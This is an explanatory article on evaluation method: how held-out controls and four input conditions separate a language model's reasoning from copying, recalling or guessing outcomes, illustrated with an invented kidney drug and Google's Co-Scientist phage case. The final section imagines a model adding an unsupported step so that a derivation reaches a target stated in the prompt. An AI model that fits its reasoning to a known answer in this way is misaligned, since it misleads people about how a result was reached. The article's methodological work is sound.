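# Testing whether a language model's scientific answers depend on the claims it was given or on results it copied

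## What the test asks and four ways a model can get the answer right

A held-out control is an experiment that tests what a language model's correct answer depended on. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, which is called the prompt. The experimenter asks the model the same question twice, once with the facts that give away the answer in the prompt and once without them, and compares the scores. Such controls are useful in science, where people now use language models to screen papers and predict the results of experiments. In both jobs, a model can be right for reasons that have little to do with the science it was given.

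Veltarin is an invented drug for chronic kidney disease. Its developers claim in a paper that a certain enzyme drives the scarring that destroys the kidney, that veltarin blocks this enzyme, and that their dose keeps it about 90 percent blocked all day. They also report a trial with 400 patients, half of them on placebo. Its primary endpoint, the measure chosen in advance to decide whether the trial succeeded, was kidney function after a year. Patients on veltarin lost less function than those on placebo, so the trial succeeded. An experimenter pastes the paper into a prompt and asks a model whether the trial met its primary endpoint, and the model answers "yes".

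The supplied claims are the statements about the enzyme, the drug and the dose, and the experimenter wants the model to reason from them. The outcome is the trial's success. An outcome-bearing fact is any sentence that states the success or lets a reader work it out without using the claims as intended.

### Four routes to "yes"

The model may have reasoned from the claims. If the enzyme causes the scarring and veltarin blocks the enzyme at the dose the patients took, their kidneys should decline more slowly. Only this route uses the mechanism in the paper, and it is hard because plenty of drugs with a plausible mechanism fail. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025, on 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments. It used papers published after March 2025 to keep the results out of the models' training data. The models got between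 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts about 20 percent. Giving the models background knowledge that experts had picked out for each question, which is similar to supplying claims, added about 3 percentage points on average. Good claims may therefore raise the score only a little when nothing reveals the outcome, and a very high score is a reason to check whether the model reached its answers another way.

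Copying is the easiest of these. The abstract of the veltarin paper reports that the drug slowed the decline, so a model can answer "yes" by repeating that result. This is what someone who wants a summary needs, but the model doesn't use the information about the enzyme. Some datasets for automated fact-checking have had the same flaw. According to *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026), Glockner and colleagues found in 2022 that the evidence in these datasets often came from the article that announced the verdict.

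The model may instead have recalled the result. If the trial's result became public before the developer finished collecting training text, that text may include it in the paper, a press release or a post on a doctors' forum. The name "veltarin" could then be enough for the model to recall the result.

The model may also have guessed well. In the 250 published cancer trials that Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) used in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, a program that always answered "positive" would score 58.4 percent. The format of a question can help as well. Accuracy on *SciPredict* was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-form ones, and lowest on numerical ones. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 picked the right option on 55.7 percent of the items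 in ARC, a set of school science questions, when given only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained and tested on the options alone scored 51 percent on a ten-option test of questions about images, where random picking would score 10 percent.

A guess can also look like scientific reasoning. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rank experimental conditions by a laboratory measurement that the agents had not seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agents' rankings agreed with one another at 0.52 and with the measurements at 0.33. Tu and colleagues trace this to simple shared assumptions, for example that more of some property always gives a better result. These assumptions carry some information. On 16 tasks built from unpublished experiments, whose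 results the agents could not have recalled or found on the web, 12 of the 13 agent set-ups still beat random ranking. The border between a rule of thumb and reasoning is not sharp. In the veltarin question, if the model would have said "yes" to any drug with a confident paragraph about its mechanism, its answer did not depend on the particular claims it was given.

### Why a correct answer does not show the route

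Suppose reasoning would give the right answer in 80 percent of trials like veltarin's, guessing in 58 percent, and copying and recall in all of them. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model reasoned rather than guessed by 0.80/0.58, or about 1.4. It multiplies the odds that the model reasoned rather than copied by 0.80, which is slight evidence for copying.

More questions of the same kind help distinguish reasoning from guessing, but not from copying. If the questions are independent, twenty correct answers out of twenty would favor reasoning over guessing by a factor of about 620, but would also favor copying over reasoning by a factor of about 87. These percentages are made up, except that the last is close to the base rate in the cancer trials, but the pattern holds wherever reasoning produces more mistakes than copying.

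Lu and Setiawan describe how Facebook in April 2020 removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021. A model that judges the claim today may weigh what a fact-checker could have read in April 2020, or it may recall what happened later. Lu and Setiawan write that a single accuracy figure "cannot tell the two apart". Asking the model to show its reasoning helps only to a limited extent. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent chain of steps may still end in a conclusion that the steps do not support.

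### Leakage, in the prompt and in the training data

Machine learning researchers called this problem leakage before large language models existed. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For example, a program that estimates yearly salaries from a table with a monthly-salary column will do very well in testing but be useless for anyone whose salary is unknown. Leakage also occurred in public competitions. Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues won a 2011 contest to predict links in a social network partly by identifying the account holders in the anonymized data, which let them look up many of the links.

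Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later gathered 20 reviews in which researchers had found such errors, covering 17 fields and 329 papers (294 in the 2023 version), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). They then reran studies that forecast civil wars. Every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. After the leakage was corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

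Whether the model can legitimately use a piece of information depends on the task. The results section of the veltarin paper is legitimate input if the task is to summarize the paper, but it is a leak if the task is to predict the trial's result from the mechanism. Before identifying leaks, an experimenter therefore has to decide what a forecaster would have known.

The leaked information can reach a language model through its input or its training data. Xu and colleagues call it feature leakage when the input contains something unavailable at the time of the decision, and parametric leakage when the training data includes the outcomes. Experimenters can control feature leakage, because they can search the prompt, edit it and run the question again. Parametric leakage is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and no one can search those for a sentence about veltarin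 and delete it. It also differs between models, since each has its own training data and its own training cutoff, the date after which that data is said to contain nothing new.

Nor does training leakage require the question, or even the paper, to appear in the training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe how later text carries traces of an outcome because the same events shaped both. A treatment guideline that lists veltarin as an option would do. They separate answer leakage, where the model has memorized the outcome itself, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed something correlated with the outcome, and they show with a simple model how far a partial trace goes. Let *h* be the probability the model would honestly give, *y* the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and *w* the weight of the leaked information, so that the forecast is

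(1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

Leakage multiplies the forecast's distance from the truth by 1 − *w* and the squared error, a common score for forecasts, by (1 − *w*)². It therefore removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error. If the honest forecast for veltarin is 0.6 and the trial succeeded, the squared error is 0.16. When *w* is one half, the forecast rises to 0.8 and the squared error falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the reduction that full memorization would give. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the truth, but stale or garbled reports may not.

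### Why a result that went into the answer cannot test it

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether a fact supports a theory that someone built to fit it. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) describes a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC and put patterns in the rocks that look like the skeletons of extinct animals. This theory fits the fossil record perfectly, but the fossil record is no reason to believe it. Under the "no double use" rule, also called use-novelty, evidence counts in favor of a theory only if nobody used it to construct the theory. Ronald Giere, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), reasons that facts built into a theory "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

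On this view, it does not matter when a result was discovered. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but it still supported the theory because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Likewise, an old trial can be a fair test of a model as long as its result was in neither the prompt nor the training data.

The rule in its bare form is too strict, as critics such as Colin Howson and Deborah Mayo have shown. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages her students' test scores. The scores are used to calculate the average, and they are also excellent evidence for it. Worrall accepts such cases, but answers that data used to fill in a detail of a theory support the detailed version only for someone who already has reason to accept the general theory. The data alone give no reason to accept the general theory. Similarly, a "yes" from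 a model that has read the results section is good evidence about the trial, but almost no evidence about whether the model can infer an outcome from a claim about an enzyme.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher is the closest parallel to the held-out control. One person sees 99 coin flips, recites them and predicts the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's hundredth prediction, because the chance of 99 lucky guesses is about one in 6 × 10²⁹ and a reliable method is a far better explanation. Maher's argument is about the method that produced the answers, as is a test of a language model. Worrall maintains in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that even here the time order has no scientific significance in itself. The argument fails if the second person has secretly watched a film of the flips,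 and a model whose training data included the outcome is in the same position.

### The inference and its two assumptions

If a model can only copy outcomes, removing them from the papers should reduce its score to the level of guessing. Suppose an experimenter has 100 papers like the veltarin one, 58 of them about successful trials, and the model is right on 96 when it sees everything. Once the outcomes are removed, a model that can only copy and always guesses "yes" should be right on 58. If the model is still right on 90, copying cannot explain that score.

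Removing the outcomes doesn't stop a model from recalling or guessing the right answer. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, removed the whole document, and average accuracy over 12 models fell from 0.73 to 0.31. The correct answers that remained included well-known public facts, such as the 2030 date for the malaria targets. A score of 90 without the outcomes also shows that the model can answer without them, but it may well have copied them when they were there.

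The inference is valid only if the edited text no longer reveals the outcome. An experimenter who deletes the results section may leave a remark that regulators approved veltarin the following year. A hint like this, which points to the outcome without stating it, is called inferential leakage. Titles can also leak the outcome. The models that Windisch and colleagues tested scored 79 to 88 percent from the title alone. If any such hint remains, a model that copies results keeps part of its score and appears to reason.

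It also requires that nothing else changed, and small changes can matter. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how models use records of past conversations, changing the heading above the supplied text shifted the use of those records by 10 to 14 points. Lu and Setiawan had a larger problem of this kind. On one fact-checking benchmark, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with all the evidence than with only the pages they could date to before the claim. But their filter also removed pages they couldn't date and left more than half the claims with no evidence, and they attributed only 3.1 of the 6.3 points to hindsight itself.

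Removing text can even cause a model to start answering from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that the presence of a passage, even an irrelevant one, makes models less likely to give an answer they know from training. Earlier work on six models found that they disregarded the trained answer in over 60 percent of such cases. A long results section may therefore keep a model from using what it has memorized about veltarin, and cutting the section may let it use that knowledge again. Its score would then not drop after the cut, and testers would mistake recall for reasoning.

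## Sorting the facts in the prompt and choosing the input conditions

Withholding the results does not by itself show whether the model used the claims, because the model may still recall or guess the answer. The experimenter therefore also has to vary the claims, which first requires deciding which parts of the prompt are claims and which reveal the result.

### Listing and marking the facts

The experimenter goes through the prompt fact by fact rather than sentence by sentence. "By blocking the enzyme, veltarin slowed the loss of kidney function" is one sentence, but it contains both a claim about the mechanism and the trial's result, so it needs two entries in the list. A useful test is whether a reader who knows nothing about kidneys or drugs could answer the question from the fact. If so, the fact is outcome-bearing. If it helps only a reader who can reason about the disease, it is a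 supplied claim. A neutral fact explains the question without favoring either answer. For the veltarin prompt, the list might look like this:

| Fact in the prompt | Mark |
|---|---|
| The enzyme drives the scarring | Claim |
| Veltarin blocks the enzyme | Claim |
| The dose keeps the enzyme about 90 percent blocked all day | Claim |
| The trial had 400 patients, half of them on placebo | Neutral |
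| The primary endpoint was kidney function after a year | Neutral |
| Patients on veltarin lost less kidney function | Outcome-bearing |
| Regulators approved veltarin the following year | Outcome-bearing |

Some facts are hard to classify. A forecaster would have had the 90 percent figure before the trial if the developers measured it in an earlier study, but not if they measured it in the trial's own patients, even though the figure doesn't show whether those patients' kidneys did better. The name "veltarin" is also hard to classify, because it gives no information about the result but may prompt the model to recall it. The experimenter should settle such cases before seeing any scores, because moving a fact from one group to another changes the comparison.

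People who build a new test can separate the groups of facts from the start. For *SciPredict*, experts recorded each experiment's set-up, measurements, background knowledge and result in separate fields. Sehwag and colleagues could then add or remove the background knowledge while always showing the set-up and withholding the result.

The list should also record every place where a fact appears. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5 percent of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere the benchmark's makers had not listed, often in a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. Two human reviewers found further copies, which suggests the true share is nearer a third. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 54 percent. A trial report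 may likewise give its main result in the title, the abstract, a figure and the conclusion.

### The four conditions and what each route predicts

The experimenter then asks each question under four conditions, all with the same neutral facts. Let *A*(*C*,*O*) be the model's accuracy, where *C* is 1 if the prompt includes the claims and 0 if it does not, and *O* is 1 if the prompt includes the outcome-bearing facts and 0 if it does not.

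- *A*(0,0) is the accuracy with neither, which is the no-claims baseline.
- *A*(1,0) is the accuracy with the claims only.
- *A*(0,1) is the accuracy with the outcomes only.
- *A*(1,1) is the accuracy with both.

Two differences matter most:

claims effect = *A*(1,0) − *A*(0,0)

gain from stated outcomes = *A*(1,1) − *A*(1,0)

The table shows what to expect on 100 trials like veltarin's, 58 of them successful. As before, reasoning from the claims gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and copying and recall always give it. A model that can't use any of these methods answers "yes". Every model in the table copies a result when it can, except the one that only guesses.

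| How the model answers | *A*(0,0) | *A*(1,0) | *A*(0,1) | *A*(1,1) | Claims effect | Gain from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the claims | 58 | 80 | 100 | 100 | +22 | +20 |
| Copies | 58 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 0 | +42 |
| Recalls the result from the drug's name | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalls the result once the claims identify the trial | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +42 | 0 |
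| Guesses "yes" every time | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

A test with the full paper cannot separate a model that reasons from a model that copies, because the two differ only in the claims-only condition. Recall from the name and guessing both give two zeros, but recall scores 100 and guessing scores 58.

The most troublesome case is when the claims themselves trigger recall. A description of an unusual enzyme may lead the model to recall a particular trial even when the drug's name does not. The claims effect is then positive, as it would be if the model had reasoned from the claims. Real models also mix different ways of reaching an answer. For example, a claims-only score of about 80 would result if the claims triggered recall of 52 results and the model answered "yes" to the other 48 questions. Counterfactual edits, which change what the claims imply, separate these cases better.

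A change in how often the model answers "yes" can also look like reasoning. If the model answered at random without the claims and said "yes" to everything with them, its accuracy would rise from 50 to 58 percent, although it had learned nothing about any particular drug. Using equal numbers of successes and failures prevents this, because both ways of answering then score 50 percent. *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) balances its benchmark this way, with 8,400 statements based on materials science papers, half of them true and half false.

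The effect of the claims must be measured in the conditions without results. In the top row of the table, adding the claims raises accuracy by 22 points when the results are absent but does not change it when they are present (*A*(1,1) − *A*(0,1) = 0). An experimenter who tested the claims only in the full paper would conclude that they don't help the model, even if it can reason from them.

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, measured a milder version of this problem. They scored automated fact-checkers on whether both the verdict and the submitted evidence were right. Switching to a better source of evidence raised the score by 9.61 points. When Chen and Li kept the old verdicts and replaced only the submitted evidence, the evidence accounted for 7.92 points. When they updated the verdicts before replacing the evidence, it accounted for 9.08. The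 difference between such figures is the interaction, which for the four conditions is

*A*(1,1) − *A*(1,0) − *A*(0,1) + *A*(0,0).

It is −22 points for the model that reasons. Chen and Li warn that their calculation divides up a change in score but does not show what caused the model's reasoning.

The claims effect can be near zero even when the claims are relevant, because the model may already know them and deleting them from the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. Restating a known fact can still help. Sehwag and colleagues found that every model they tested already knew more than 70 percent of the background facts, but most did better when the prompt included those facts than when it contained only the unfamiliar ones. The claims effect therefore measures what stating the claims in the prompt adds, which can include reminding the model of facts it already knows.

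### Dropping one fact and keeping one fact

The four conditions treat the claims as a single block. To find out which claim mattered, the experimenter can run leave-one-out conditions, which drop one claim and keep the rest, and keep-one conditions, which keep only one claim. Ten claims would require 20 such conditions, whereas testing every combination would require 1,024.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel give the usual leave-one-out formula in *AttriBoT* (2024). It is the drop in the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its response when one source disappears from the prompt. Accuracy works in the same way. Let *S*(*ab*) be the score with components *a* and *b*, *S*(*a*) and *S*(*b*) the scores with one of them, and *S*(∅) the score with neither. For component *a*,

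keep-one effect = *S*(*a*) − *S*(∅)

leave-one-out effect = *S*(*ab*) − *S*(*b*).

The leave-one-out effect minus the keep-one effect is *S*(*ab*) − *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) + *S*(∅), which is the interaction again, so the two tests give the same result only when the interaction is zero.

The interaction between two facts is negative when they are redundant. If the abstract and the results section both report that veltarin worked, a model that copies the result will score 100 with either or both and 58 with neither. Dropping either one leaves the score at 100, so the leave-one-out test suggests that neither matters, while the keep-one test gives each 42 points.

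Complementary facts make the interaction positive. For example, the claim that an enzyme causes the scarring doesn't help unless the prompt also says that veltarin blocks that enzyme. If the model scores 58 with neither claim, 58 with either one alone, and 80 with both, each claim has a keep-one effect of zero and a leave-one-out effect of 22 points.

Complementary facts can be hard to detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test with invented words planted in the training data of a program that classifies requests. One pair was interchangeable, and another was complementary, meaning that its words worked only together. The expected pattern appeared in every test item for the interchangeable pair, but in only 3 to 6 percent of items for the complementary pair.

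Passages in a prompt are often redundant in practice. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared a model's accuracy with no passages, with all of them, with only the highest-ranked ones, and with all but the highest-ranked ones. For Qwen3-32B and one ranking method, the top passage alone recovered 86 percent of the accuracy gain from the full set. Removing that passage lost only 25 percent of the gain, because the others could largely replace it.

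Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the effect of removing a passage reveals what a model already knew. They further trained three models on cybersecurity texts, then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the extra training. They used scores from four attribution methods to try to identify the passages that the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. A leave-one-out effect near zero can therefore mean that a fact is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model already knows it.

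Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when an experimenter misses a copy. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered the listed location of the key fact, but left a copy elsewhere in the document. Between 76 and 94 percent of the answers remained correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20 to 53 percent remained correct. Between 41 and 56 percent of the answers stayed correct when one location was covered but became wrong when all the known ones were. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and some facts were still visible in a figure or logo after the known copies were covered.

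Covering one passage tests whether the answer needed that passage, and covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read. In a held-out control, the experimenter should therefore remove all the facts that reveal the outcome together. Removing or keeping single facts is more useful for the claims, where the experimenter wants to know which part of the mechanism the model relied on.

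### "Experiments or Outcomes?"

Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro ran all four conditions in *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026). They gave models a scientific hypothesis and asked whether it was feasible. The models saw the hypothesis alone, with descriptions of the experiments that tested it, with the outcomes of those experiments, or with both. The descriptions serve as the supplied claims, so the hypothesis alone corresponds to *A*(0,0) and the hypothesis with descriptions to *A*(1,0).

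A language model extracted up to ten experiments and five outcomes from each source paper, describing each in one or two sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 615 samples and averaged five runs. They also ran versions of the test that revealed a random half of the experiments, the outcomes or both.

On hypotheses from *Matter-of-Fact*, where chance is 0.50, accuracy with everything revealed was as follows:

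| Model | Hypothesis alone | With experiments | With outcomes | With both | Claims effect | Gain from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

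The claims effect is negative for every model except GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.67 to 0.53 when it read the experiment descriptions without the outcomes. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models take an experiment on the same topic as support for the hypothesis, even if it tested something else. Adding the outcomes produces a sizable gain for four models, but most of that gain offsets the loss from the experiment descriptions.

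The table gives little support to the claim in Mohammadi and colleagues' abstract that outcomes "tend to improve accuracy beyond what internal knowledge alone provides". Compared with the hypothesis alone, outcomes raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for two. The average rose by less than one point, while individual scores varied by 3 to 5 points from run to run. All five models did worse with outcomes on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5.1, for example, fell from 0.42 to 0.33. This does not prove that the outcomes did harm, because on a balanced set the coefficient can fall at the same accuracy when a model stops favoring one label.

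Their other statement, that outcomes are generally more reliable than experiment descriptions, holds for four of the five models. Even complete experiment descriptions hurt four models, although the abstract warns only that incomplete ones may hurt. Revealing only half of the descriptions lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 5 points, to 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also brought GPT-5.1 slightly below its score with the hypothesis alone.

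In four models, however, revealing half the outcomes gave slightly higher accuracy than revealing all of them. These half-reveal results need some caution because in five of them the macro-F1 score, an average over the two labels, exceeds accuracy. That cannot happen if every answer is one of the two labels, so some answers may have contained no valid label.

Every statement in the second dataset, REASONS, is true, so accuracy there measures only how often a model says "feasible". Outcomes raised that accuracy by about 7 points on average over the hypothesis alone, a larger gain than on the first dataset. When GPT-4o saw descriptions of the experiments, its accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.98 on REASONS but fell from 0.60 to 0.55 on *Matter-of-Fact*. The simplest explanation is that the descriptions made it say "feasible" more often, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

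The models' score of about 0.66 with the outcomes in the prompt is also surprisingly low. When Jansen and colleagues put the whole source paper in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.96 on *Matter-of-Fact*, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.00 on a subset. The weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71. These are different models from the five in the table, but the gap suggests that the extracted outcomes often lacked the detail needed to answer the question, or that the models failed to use it. The study therefore provides little evidence about copying, because a model cannot copy an answer that the prompt does not contain.

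### What to fix before running

Each step so far involves choices that can change the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models shift their answers toward a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule. Depending on the combination, a researcher could report a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Trying another combination takes only seconds and costs pennies, so it is easy to try many and report one.

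Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The plan should give the full wording of every prompt, the exact model version and settings, and the rule for handling refusals and unreadable answers. It should also disclose how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand, because they may have picked the one that gave the result they expected. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds that evaluators who adjust a test should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For a held-out control, the plan should include the marked list of facts and the text of all four conditions.

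Testers also need to decide how many times to run each question. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores varied between identical runs even when temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, was zero. Background knowledge raises scores on *SciPredict* by an average of 3 points, and a rise of that size in a single run could be chance. Repeats reduce this noise, but ten runs on 100 papers still provide evidence about only 100 papers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeated answers to the same question as independent gives unreliable statistics.

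Finally, the experimenter should write down which result would count as failure. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, recorded the direction and size of each expected result before scoring its final test data, along with the text it would publish if that result did not appear. Nine of the 13 results came out as specified. Chen and Li set a rule in advance for deciding whether giving models more text changed the value of better evidence. The effect was 3 to 4 points on one dataset, but the other datasets did not meet the rule, and they reported the result as a failure.

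For 100 papers like veltarin's, the plan might specify five runs per paper in each condition, for a total of 2,000 answers. A claims effect of at least 10 points would support the idea that the model uses the claims, an effect of less than 5 points would count as failure, and anything in between would be inconclusive. The plan also needs a minimum for *A*(1,1), perhaps 90 percent. If a model scores below that minimum with the results in the prompt, the experimenter should check the extracted facts and the question before interpreting the other conditions. The five models in *Experiments or Outcomes?* scored 64 to 66 percent, so all of them would have fallen below the minimum.

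## When the prompt already contains the result

The veltarin paper gives its result where readers would expect it. In real research, the person writing the prompt often already knows the answer, and the answer can enter the prompt in ways that are harder to spot.

### How results get in

Sometimes the question contains the result. "Explain why veltarin slowed the loss of kidney function" reveals the outcome even if the experimenter has deleted the abstract and the results section. A title such as "Veltarin preserves kidney function" also reveals it, and the experimenter may include one by attaching an earlier report or pasting in a list of references. If the model can search the web, a bare reference may also lead it to the full text.

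In mathematical work, the prompt often states the result the model is supposed to reach. When asked to show that a certain formula holds, the model knows where the derivation must end and only has to find steps that get there. An expected plot also gives the model a target if it can keep adjusting its calculation until the curve looks right.

People who know the answer also give hints, often without meaning to, through the background they include, the way they word the question, and their reactions to what the model writes. Suppose an experimenter asks a yes-or-no question about each of 100 veltarin-like trials, and follows up with "are you sure?" only when the answer is wrong. A model that always starts with "yes" and changes its answer when challenged would be right on 58 trials at first and on all 100 after the follow-up.

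### Google's Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several agents built on the language model Gemini propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known test was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage keeps its DNA in a protein shell called a capsid, and most phages have a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail can attach to only certain bacteria.

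Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are stretches of DNA that lie in a bacterium's chromosome until a phage activates them. They then make their own capsids and pack themselves inside, but they have no genes for tails. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had reached many species of bacteria, even though a phage can often infect only one species. Their experiments showed that bursting cells release tailless cf-PICI capsids, which then attach to loose tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species the particle can enter.

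Costa explains how the test came about in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* His laboratory had first asked Co-Scientist how conjugation, another way in which bacteria exchange DNA, gets started. Nobody had answered this in 70 years, and checking the system's top hypothesis would have taken months. Penadés therefore proposed a question whose answer the two laboratories had already found but not published. They could score the reply at once, but the people preparing the test now knew the answer and could have leaked it, which nobody could have done with the conjugation question.

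Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so reach more hosts. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that this matched the mechanism they had confirmed in the laboratory. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write that the system reached the hypothesis "with only minimal background information" and that it "precisely matched" the discovery. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the hypothesis had not appeared in print and that nobody on the team had shared the findings.

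However, the magazine *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the material supplied to Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper from Penadés's group with a closely related finding. In that paper, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues showed that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from phages. They also found cf-PICIs in both of the main groups of bacteria. According to the paper's title, this family of islands "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature".

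A reader who knew nothing about phages could work out from this title that cf-PICIs spread by stealing phage tails, which answers the question. The title is outcome-bearing by the test used earlier for marking facts, and it contains most of what the researchers counted as a match. Neither the title nor the paper's abstract mentions that the tails come from many kinds of phage, including some that infect other species.

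Penadés replied that the pieces of the answer had already been published, but separately. One is the 2023 finding. Another is that a phage's tail determines which bacteria it can infect, which he says biologists had known for years. Combining the two takes an inference, though a short one, and the human team seems to have reasoned in much the same way. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, 2025) reports that an earlier study had found cf-PICIs in multiple host species, which led to the idea that their capsids might join the tails of other phages.

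The researchers had the same paper and still needed years, which counts in the system's favor. Penadés says they had wrongly assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is already a complete, infectious particle. But those years also included the experiments that proved the mechanism, whereas Co-Scientist only had to propose it. Penadés says that the system gave "just the final picture" and that many of the new ideas in his team's paper were missing from its output, so "precisely matched" is true only of the main idea. He was impressed that the system suggested studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that determine which tails a capsid can take, but the 2023 paper had already listed genes for such proteins in a cf-PICI.

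Accounts of what the system received also differ. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, writes that the researchers supplied only public information from before their discovery, which could include the 2023 paper. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) lists Costa's research question, his introduction and his references. Scientific introductions often end with the main finding, so it matters whether Costa's did. Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, mentions web search, research papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually".

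The team also gave the question to other leading models, and Dolan reports that none produced the correct hypothesis. According to some reports, other systems failed even with the answer in the prompt. Neither Dolan's account nor the abstract by Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues mentions such a test. If it happened, it would show that those systems failed to use the answer, but not whether Co-Scientist could have produced the hypothesis without it.

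Rerunning the same version of Co-Scientist with and without the 2023 paper would show whether the hypothesis depended on that paper. One set of runs would use the original material. The other would use the same material without the paper and every sentence or reference that repeats its finding. Web search would have to be off in both sets, because the 2023 paper is free to read and the full answer has been public since 2025.

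Suppose the tail hypothesis ranks first in 18 of 20 runs with the paper in the prompt. If it still ranks first in 17 of 20 runs without the paper, the system did not need the paper in its prompt, although Gemini may have learned the finding in training. If it ranks first in only 3 of 20, the system did need the paper.

In the second case, the system may still have reasoned from the paper. To test this, the experimenter could edit the paper to say that cf-PICIs make their own tails and steal only capsids. A system that repeats the paper's main finding would answer that cf-PICIs spread by stealing capsids. One that reasons should conclude that a stolen capsid does not help them enter new species, because the tail determines the host.

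### Derivations fitted to a known answer

A derivation should establish its result, but someone who knows the result can also choose steps that lead to it. Let *c* be the concentration of veltarin in the kidney and *K* the concentration that blocks half of the enzyme. In the simplest model of how a drug binds, the share of the enzyme it blocks is

*c* / (*c* + *K*).

If *c* is nine times *K*, the drug blocks 9/10 of the enzyme, or 90 percent. Now suppose the task in the prompt is to show that the drug blocks 95 percent. The model could add that veltarin builds up in the kidney to twice the stated concentration. The blocked share would then be 18/19, or 94.7 percent, which rounds to 95. Nothing in the prompt supports this step, and the model would be adding it only to reach the target, but it looks reasonable because drugs do build up in tissues.

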